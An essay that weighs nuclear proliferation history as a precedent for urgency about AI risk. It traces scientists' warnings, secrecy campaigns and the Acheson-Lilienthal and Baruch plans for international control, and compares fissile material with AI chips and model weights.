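# Nuclear proliferation as a precedent for urgency about AI risk

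## What is being compared, and how urgency can be measured

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to more states or groups. Governments began trying to prevent it almost as soon as the weapons existed. The United States exploded the first atomic device on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another three weeks later. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan for world control of atomic energy to the United Nations. In 1968 governments began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which is still the main legal barrier to new nuclear states. People who want quick action on advanced AI often cite this record as proof that governments can act when a technology frightens them enough.

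In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critical essay, Gibbons (2026) calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and the media, and thinks it has prevailed over more than fifty other analogies, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, point to nuclear weapons in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) as a global risk that the world has already governed. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses the same history to argue for federal rules that would secure American leadership. Both pieces call for government action, but they differ on what governments should hurry to do. The precedent cannot settle that disagreement, because alarm about atomic energy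 in the 1940s produced both the bomb and the plans to control it.

The appeal to precedent depends on three claims, each of which could be false even if the others were true: that governments once treated a new technology as an emergency, that doing so achieved something, and that AI is similar enough in timing and stakes to deserve the same response.

There is good evidence for the emergency. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that between 1944 and 1951 great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race, and influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, considers the popular account too simple. That account holds that the shock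 of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but several people at the centre of events believed they could not stop it.

Whether the effort worked is a separate question. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* opens by noting that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while virtually every other invention of the 1940s has spread around the world. Treaties may explain the low number, but so may the expense of making a bomb or alliances that made one unnecessary. The precedent supports treaties for AI only if nuclear treaties were a substantial part of the reason.

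The claim that AI is similar to nuclear weapons draws the most criticism. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one crude bomb transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, says nuclear-style governance may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer thinks genetic engineering is the better model.

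Someone who accepts that governments treated nuclear proliferation as an emergency, but doubts the rest of the comparison, can conclude only that governments are capable of alarm. That is a fair reply to people who think politicians never act on technical warnings, but it does not show that alarm about AI would be useful or justified.

### Fissile material, chips and model weights

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus. In a few materials, each fission also releases more neutrons, which can split neighbouring nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies away; if exactly one, it runs steadily, as in a power reactor; if more than one, it grows exponentially. If every fission causes two more, eighty doublings give about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of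 uranium. The reaction also needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that will sustain it. *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) explains that the first bomb used in war reached that mass by firing one piece of uranium at another, while modern designs squeeze a single sphere with explosives, because denser material has a smaller critical mass.

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain this reaction, is the hard part of building a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the useful form, uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers must separate atoms that differ only slightly in mass. Plutonium is easier to purify, but engineers must first make it in a reactor. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts uranium separation alone at about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan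 Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculated that some 80% of the money went to plants for producing fissile material and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the weapons. Wellerstein adds that German scientists were not very far behind in understanding, but Germany never came close to an industrial programme.

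Those proportions explain why governments later tried to stop the spread by controlling nuclear material rather than design knowledge. Basic design principles "have been widely known for decades and cannot be controlled", according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity. Such a rule works because the material is scarce and physical, and inspectors can weigh it.

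Proliferation is also different from an arms race, in which states that already have nuclear weapons build more of them. Proliferation is an increase in the number of states that have them. In the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads, by the count of the Union of Concerned Scientists, and nearly all of them were American or Soviet. Stockpiles have fallen by about three quarters since that peak, even though North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons. Arms control covers limits on both stockpiles and spread, and nonproliferation is the part that deals with spread. In AI, competition between American and Chinese developers looks more like an arms race, while the release of a powerful model to anyone who wants it looks more like proliferation. A policy that helps with one can worsen the other, as denying a rival the means to build advanced AI might slow its spread but intensify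 the race.

Much of the debate about controlling the spread of AI concerns what could play the role that fissile material plays for nuclear weapons. The usual candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions, until it performs well. Those numbers are the model's weights, and for most purposes they are the model. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at any time, needs very large quantities of chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the argument that chips can be treated as a counterpart of fissile material because they are tangible and few companies make them.

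Hatz also reports that the parallel has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect than hidden uranium, and weights have no direct nuclear equivalent. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than its makers needed to train it, while someone who steals a bomb design still has to build an enrichment plant. Controls on chips can therefore slow the making of a new frontier model but do little about one that has already leaked.

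### Four measures of urgency

Almost any official can call a problem urgent, so the word needs some tests. The table gives four, each with a nuclear example.

| Measure | Nuclear example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the matter up | The physicist Niels Bohr brought the danger of a postwar arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| How soon a formal proposal follows the warning | Ten months passed between Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan | Zaidi and Dafoe |
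| How soon a binding rule follows | Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and twenty-three before the NPT | Vermeer |
| What governments give up | NPT members without nuclear weapons put all their nuclear material under safeguards | Office of Technology Assessment |

The nuclear case does very well on some of these measures and poorly on others. Heads of government heard the warning more than a year before anyone used the weapon, and a formal plan came quickly. Binding treaties took most of a generation. Even the IAEA, much weaker than the world authority proposed in 1946, did not open until 1957. So a demand that governments treat AI "like nuclear weapons" could mean a plan within ten months or a treaty within twenty-three years, and people who make the demand rarely say which.

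The intervals also depend on the starting point. The bombing of Hiroshima is the conventional choice because everyone heard about it. The formal proposal came about two years after Bohr met Churchill, and almost seven years after the letter by Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard reached Roosevelt in 1939. That letter, however, won support for a nuclear programme, and control came up later. The starting point is harder to choose for AI because there is no single event that everybody accepts as the warning.

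Looking at what governments give up is probably the best way to avoid being misled by their speeches. This measure also needs care, because a government can offer to give something up and never do it. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under certain conditions, but the negotiations failed and it gave up nothing. The NPT placed its heaviest duties on countries that had no bomb. A measure of sacrifice therefore has to record which states made the sacrifice and whether the most powerful were among them.

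### What researchers have taken from the comparison

The proposals in the academic literature on AI and nuclear history are more modest than the demands in political slogans. For the 2025 review, Hatz selected 43 articles, preprints and policy reports in English by searching scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web, then following up reference lists. The selected works had AI risk or governance as their main subject and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

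That filter excludes sceptics who argue that the comparison misleads people but recommend nothing further, so the 43 cannot be read as a poll of experts on whether the comparison is sound. Hatz sets out the critics' main objections separately: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the risk in a way they did not after Hiroshima.

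The works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, which researchers compare with the years around the discovery of fission and the first attempts at governance. The second is international security, including how rival states might deter each other from trying to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task. The third is international institutions and agreements, where researchers often use the IAEA as a model and often criticize it. The fourth and newest is domestic safety regulation, where the useful comparison is often with how governments oversee and insure nuclear power stations and investigate their accidents. Much of this work has little to do with urgency, since a country could, for example, copy the liability rules for nuclear power without hurrying.

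Hatz's central finding is that researchers benefit from the comparison even where the two technologies differ. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and strategic stability to describe a contest between states. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, for instance, combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race and found that investment in safety can raise risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Researchers also draw cautionary lessons from nuclear history. Ord infers from Soviet spies' success in getting through the Manhattan Project's security that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve a comfortable lead. Finally, the comparison makes radical proposals respectable to discuss, such as an international monopoly over the key resources for AI, because serious people in the 1940s proposed one over dangerous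 nuclear activity.

The three uses Hatz describes are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they give weaker support to the argument for urgency. Concepts and warnings are useful whether or not AI is an emergency. The licence for radical proposals is more relevant to urgency, but an idea is no wiser because statesmen once considered it, and the boldest proposals of the 1940s failed. Anyone who wants AI treated as an emergency still has to show that the timing and the stakes are similar to those of the nuclear case, and none of the three uses shows this.

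### Reasoning from one case

There has been only one nuclear age. Zaidi and Dafoe call this the "n=1" problem. They argue that the outcome alone is poor evidence, because a single large shock to the people making decisions could have changed it. They recommend studying how leaders reacted to information, formed beliefs and chose strategies instead. Ord similarly asks readers to treat the history "not as a map" but as another traveller's account of a nearby land.

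The problem is worse for some questions than for others. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb, so Ord can compare several attempts. There are dozens of cases to draw on for whether countries choose to arm. Vermeer notes that many nations could have acquired nuclear weapons, that ten did, and that one of these, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. But great powers have negotiated over international control of a newly invented atomic bomb only once, and arguments for urgency about AI rely heavily on that episode.

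People pick the nuclear case largely because it alarmed governments, which makes it a biased sample of how governments respond to new technology. Röhrlich observes that every major innovation since the telegraph has prompted calls for international rules, so such calls alone don't set the nuclear case apart. Vermeer considers nuclear technology alongside the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none of the four is a perfect analogue for AI. A fair test would also need cases where governments ignored experts' warnings about a technology, including any where ignoring them turned out to be harmless.

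We also cannot tell from a single case which of several simultaneous causes produced the urgency. The bomb appeared at the end of a catastrophic war, and the government that held it had just used it on two cities. Nobody knows whether the weapon would have produced the same urgency in peacetime, after a test in an empty desert. That peacetime case is the relevant one for AI, which has had no Hiroshima.

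## 1933–1945: scientists warn before the bomb exists

By the time of Hiroshima, a few physicists had been worrying about atomic bombs for years, one of them for more than a decade. They had to argue from theory about a weapon nobody had seen, which makes this the part of nuclear history closest to the position of people who now worry about advanced AI.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the autumn of 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard reasoned that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could release energy on an industrial scale and could also make a bomb. He already had some idea of the political consequences because, as Ord recounts, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World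 Set Free* the year before. In the novel, atomic weapons give attackers such an advantage that countries have to form a world government.

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and wanted the government to keep it secret. The War Office declined, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after Szilard warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Wellerstein examined the patent in a post on the blog Restricted Data and found that it didn't describe a bomb, or really a reactor either. Szilard did not know which element would work. Much of the scheme relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons, and one of the proposed reactions would have used more energy than it released. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable in 1934 to regard Szilard as something of a crank. This makes it awkward to hold Szilard up as a model, because the warning was right but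 someone hearing it at the time had no good way of knowing that.

It isn't clear what the patent was for. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, treats it as an attempt to control what others did with the idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard hoped to get the British authorities interested enough to pay for research. Grace later wrote a 2015 study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the motive is uncertain and that the patent achieved neither aim. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) still lists the patent as a reasonably good case of someone acting early on a novel danger that most experts ignored. Its main benefit was probably that Szilard had a five-year head start in thinking about chain reactions when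 physicists announced the discovery of fission in January 1939.

### The campaign to withhold fission results

In early 1939, the obvious question was whether each fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on this secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought a careful scientist should play it down, while Szilard thought a careful person should assume it would happen and take precautions. Ord notes the same confusion in arguments about AI, where researchers think it conservative not to predict rapid progress and safety experts think it conservative to plan for it.

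On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He explained the danger but asked for nothing definite, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later, Fermi told Joliot-Curie by letter that he too was trying to understand uranium fission, so the French knew they had competition. Fermi did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold the result back, and Fermi, outvoted, agreed to ask the journal to delay publication.

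The cable finally went to Paris on 31 March. Weart describes a fairly sophisticated scheme in which physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results in manuscript. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to co-operate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite doubting that it could work.

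Joliot-Curie's group refused for sensible reasons. They thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, because physicists then imagined one containing tons of natural uranium. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, was the idea of two Central European refugees loosely connected to Columbia. If they kept quiet while others published, they might lose funding for their work on nuclear power. They had also seen a mistaken press report that Americans had already announced the key result. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

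On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart says the campaign for secrecy came "within an inch of success", which seems too generous. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of hearing about fission. A pact not to publish might have delayed the news by some months, but it could hardly have kept physicists elsewhere from making the same measurement.

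The episode also illustrates what Ord, following Nick Bostrom and colleagues, calls the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can release something, the party most optimistic about the consequences decides for all of them, even if the rest think it unwise. Fermi avoided the problem in New York by accepting a majority vote, but nobody could hold a vote that bound the scientists in Paris.

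Censorship succeeded a year later. The American government still took little interest, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested to Szilard that scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactor design, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one that predicted the element now called plutonium. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, got Fermi to keep quiet about how well graphite worked in a reactor. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists review papers on fission before publication. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject.

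Ernest Lawrence, one of the most powerful physicists in the country, told Breit that he would have opposed secrecy six months earlier but that America was now "essentially on a war basis". The case for secrecy had hardly changed since 1939, but German troops were now pursuing what was left of the French army.

It is hard to say how much this censorship achieved. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. German scientists also worked out the value of plutonium for themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner.

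### The fear of a German bomb

Szilard also responded to the danger by helping America build the weapon. He, Teller and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Einstein (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, told the president that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain and that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" were conceivable. He wrote that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked Roosevelt to act quickly to secure uranium ore, find money for experiments and appoint someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists. He closed by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

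The letter does not propose keeping the bomb out of everyone's hands. An agreement with Hitler was hardly an option, so fear that the weapon would spread became a reason to build it first. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, reasoned the same way in 1940. They calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, and advised the British government to start work at once because the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one.

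Historians have come to doubt the common claim that the letter started the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, but the work got little money for three years. Ord puts the total at $15 million, less than a hundredth of what the government spent in the next three. The real push came from Britain, where an official committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. The chairman of the American committee filed the report away, and the scientists did not see it until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. Wellerstein told Grace that the timetable would have been much the same if Einstein had never written. Grace also found no sign that the uranium committee caused the later acceleration. Ord gives Szilard more credit for getting the government involved at all, but agrees that the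 major commitment followed Oliphant's visit.

So even when the most famous scientist alive made the argument for building the bomb to a sympathetic president, it took three years to produce an emergency programme. By then the German programme was fading. Its physicists never made the case for a large industrial effort, and the authorities gave it lower priority in 1942. The Allies did surprisingly little to find this out until after the Normandy landings in 1944. In 1943 some American scientists so feared German radioactive poisons that they began theoretical work on similar weapons. Einstein said after the war that he would have "done nothing" had he known the Germans would fail. Ord still thinks that racing Germany was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and it is hard to disagree, though the same evidence was compatible with there being no race.

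### Appeals for control, 1944–1945

As Germany's defeat approached, some of the people involved began to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union instead. Bohr argued that America and Britain should tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it and form a partnership with it to control the weapon. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bohr knew the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942 and expected them to spare no effort to catch up. The account gives no estimate of how many years that would take, but Bohr's argument did not depend on one because he believed the project was already no longer secret.

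Churchill flatly rejected the idea. Roosevelt seemed more receptive, and Ord believes Bohr had won him over. But when the two leaders met in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, they wrote that the suggestion to tell the world about the bomb, with a view to international control, "is not accepted" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, 1944; "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project). They added that they might use the bomb against Japan, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

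Roosevelt had not consulted his own experts. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, complained to his colleague James Conant that the president had "thought the matter only part way through" (Atomic Archive, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944). Bush feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would provoke the Soviet Union into an extraordinary effort of its own and end in a catastrophic war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, encouraged Bush and Conant to set out an alternative, and they wrote a memorandum at the end of September. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility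 in the world.

The estimate was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, nearly five years after the memorandum and four years after Hiroshima. The memorandum had little immediate effect on policy. Stimson put the choice between secrecy and international control to Roosevelt in March 1945, but Roosevelt died the following month without deciding.

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory made the last of these appeals in June 1945. The Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck, who chaired the committee, dealt with two main problems, according to CERN Courier: whether to bomb a Japanese city, and how to control fissile material and verify an agreement. The report argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement, and recommended first demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island.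 It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after America revealed the weapon, and that other countries might then take three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight or ten to draw level.

The government's scientific advisers, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, considered a harmless demonstration of the bomb that June but reluctantly concluded that none would work. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Harry Truman, the new president, not to use the bomb before giving Japan detailed surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman. According to Physics Today (1987), Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Stimson had prevented it.

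### What early warning changed

Grace and Ord reach different conclusions about secrecy, partly because they look at different kinds of secrecy. Grace examined physicists who withheld papers from an enemy that did little spying. Grace concluded that withholding papers probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Ord puts more weight on the government's later attempt to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, an ally with an excellent network of agents. A summary of the British report reached Moscow in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw it. By one Soviet estimate, the spies eventually supplied 10,000 typed pages.

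Ord advises against postponing AI safety work because he estimates from this record that even a developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. He concedes that the Soviet Union may have had unusual advantages, including many sympathisers in Western universities. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds the explanation that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. The two studies are compatible. Researchers who agree among themselves may be able to delay a rival, but a government should not plan on keeping its lead over a determined rival.

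Szilard's most lasting achievement may have been his unintended contribution to permanent nuclear secrecy. Wellerstein traces the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project to the physicists' voluntary censorship, and says that those who set up the secrecy expected it to be temporary. Its permanence made the openness that Bohr and Bush wanted much harder to achieve. Ord judges that the atomic scientists showed great foresight and had some notable successes, while "not obviously creating good effects overall".

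The scientists' warnings reached heads of government in 1939 and again in 1944. During the war, officials took the advice that helped them build the bomb and keep it secret, but rejected the advice about sharing or controlling it. No warning delayed the bombing of Hiroshima or prevented the arms race that Bohr feared. But written proposals for inspection and an international authority existed almost a year before the bombing, and Bush drew on the same ideas for the new plan he offered the government in November 1945.

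## 1945–1949: the attempt at international control of atomic energy

By the end of 1945 the United States officially favoured international control. Truman promised in October to seek it. On 15 November America, Britain and Canada declared that they would share the industrial uses of atomic energy once enforceable safeguards existed, and proposed a United Nations commission to work out the details. Under Bush's plan that month, countries would first pool basic science and then admit inspectors, and America would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last step. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a modified version. He had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that he turned to co-operation after finding that it did not.

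In Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet government agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, describes the bargain. The Americans wanted the commission to proceed by stages, so that each stage could build confidence before the next began. The Soviets wanted it to answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. Both got what they wanted, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. By the summer, the two governments were deadlocked over the stages and the veto.

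### The case against relying on inspectors

Byrnes had meanwhile asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. Bush, Conant and Groves sat on it. Acheson wanted technical advice, so the committee took on five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and wrote much of the draft. By their own account, the consultants first met on 23 January and gave the problem almost all their time for more than seven weeks. Their report, dated 16 March, is officially titled *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* but is known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

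The consultants thought it would not work to let each country develop atomic energy, make it promise not to build bombs, and send inspectors to check. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve the same steps for most of the way from the mine to the finished product, so an inspector who found a suspicious plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the output. To be sure that nobody was diverting material, inspectors would have to watch every stage, which would take a great many of them. They would also have to know as much as the scientists they were watching, and few good scientists would want to do police work.

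The consultants also objected to the presence of so many foreign inspectors, which Wu quotes them as saying would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Their most fundamental objection was that inspection left the rivalry between countries in place. If countries could own dangerous plants, each would suspect its neighbours of planning to misuse theirs, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

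### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The consultants proposed to change what counted as an offence. If only an international body could mine uranium, a country that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules whatever it wanted the ore for, and nobody would need to establish its intentions. The violation would also be evident at the first step, long before the country could have a bomb.

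The international body was to be an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would begin by surveying and taking control of the world's uranium and thorium. These were the only known raw materials for atomic energy, and the consultants thought geology made the task manageable. The Authority would then run the mines, the refineries, the plants that separate uranium-235 and the reactors that make plutonium. America would eventually hand over its factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The Authority would also do research, including research on bombs, so that nobody could get ahead of it by a secret discovery. The consultants hoped this work would attract able people who would not want to join a body that only did inspections.

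They classed all these activities as dangerous. Countries and private companies could carry out safe activities under licence: running small research reactors, producing radioactive materials, and operating power stations on fuel that was unfit for bombs. The Authority would have to keep revising the boundary between safe and dangerous activities as knowledge advanced.

The safe category depended heavily on denaturing, an idea of Oppenheimer's. The Authority would mix fissile material with another isotope of the same element, which chemists could not separate. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with large, complex plants, and that future discoveries might make denatured material usable in weapons.

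Questions about denaturing began almost as soon as the government published the plan on 28 March. According to the Department of State's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety it offered. Wu observed in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice, and Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative technical fix whose weakness the planners could plausibly have foreseen. Without it, the plan would have had to class power stations as dangerous, and countries would have had much less to gain by joining.

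The consultants wanted all the other countries to notice at once, and have time to respond, if a government seized an Authority plant on its own soil. They did not think they could stop a determined government from doing so. One of them imagined a dictator in "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to throw out the international staff. The dictator would still have to turn the material into weapons, and the consultants estimated that making enough of them to be a serious threat would take about a year. Meanwhile, the other members would go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country would hold a decisive share if the scheme collapsed.

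Conant and Groves thought the consultants had played down inspection too much, since somebody would still have to look for hidden mines and factories. The consultants replied that getting from ore to bombs took too vast an effort for any country to conceal. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, but argued that absolute security was unattainable.

The most awkward question was what would happen to America's bombs while the Authority took over. The consultants wanted to leave this to the negotiators, because a timetable implied distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted on discussing it. By April 1946 the American army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, and Bush argued that America now depended on the bomb for its military strength. Wu recounts that Groves wanted to show "where the American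 people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants reluctantly added a section on the stages of the transition, but they gave no date for America to stop making bombs and did not say what would happen to its existing ones.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

On 18 March Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch brought in bankers and a mining engineer. The consultants declined to stay on under him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and persuaded Truman to approve important changes to it.

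Baruch presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946. It kept the Authority but reduced what it would own. Mining executives had objected to international ownership, so the Authority would have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, and mines could stay in national or private hands under its control. Baruch also thought the public had been led to expect too much of denaturing.

Baruch's larger change was to add punishments. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed writing penalties into the plan because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Baruch thought a warning would be worth little without them, especially since he believed it might come only three months before the bombs. He wanted a list of offences, such as possessing a bomb or seizing an Authority plant, with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for each. No member of the Security Council could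 veto the punishment.

Baruch's stand against the veto was strange. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the ultimate punishment was war, and that no veto could stop countries from fighting a violator if they chose to. The United States had insisted on the veto when it helped write the UN Charter a year earlier, because it would not let other countries send American troops into action. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the issue strategically irrelevant. They suggest that Baruch stressed its importance to the public so strongly that he left himself little room to compromise.

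Baruch said more clearly than the consultants had that America would stop making bombs and destroy its stock once an adequate system of control was working. But he gave no dates and did not define "adequate", so America would still disarm last. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of raw materials at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the Americans could find out about Soviet uranium and then withdraw, having given up very little. The consultants had also put a survey first, but Baruch made the problem worse by adding punishments that American officials expected to need mainly against the Soviet Union.

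Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones, which were all American, within three months. Two committees would work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to ensure compliance. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In later talks the Soviets accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but they refused to host permanent inspectors and offered almost nothing on how to find undeclared plants.

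The United States and the Soviet Union were each asking the other to take the first irreversible risk. Meanwhile, the United States kept making bombs, and it tested one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific less than a month after the talks opened.

### Congress and public opinion

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946. After a long fight over the role of the army, the Act put American atomic energy under a civilian commission. It made the government the owner of fissile material and created a class of secrets called "restricted data", with punishments for passing them on to help a foreign country. It also forbade exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

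Another clause gave precedence to any future treaty on international control, so the Act did not contradict Baruch's offer. But it ended American help to Britain, which had joined in building the bomb and had Roosevelt's written promise of full collaboration after the war. A Soviet official could reasonably question whether Congress would share with the Soviet Union what it withheld from Britain. Wu thinks the debate and the secrecy provisions may well have made other countries doubt that America would give up its monopoly.

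Polls help explain why Congress put secrecy first. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought that other countries would soon have it anyway. In October 67% wanted the major powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. American officials noticed that approval of international control fell whenever a pollster mentioned "bomb secrets".

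Scientists tried hard to explain that there was no single secret to keep, but they had little success. By October 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, about 60% of Americans believed that the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. Most people were clearly worried, but their worry did not commit them to any particular remedy, so politicians could cite the polls as easily for keeping the bomb as for sharing it.

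### The vote and the stalemate

In October 1946 the commission's scientific committee reported finding no basis in the known facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". The committee had deliberately left politics out. Its Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical, because the information behind them was incomplete and had come mostly from the Americans.

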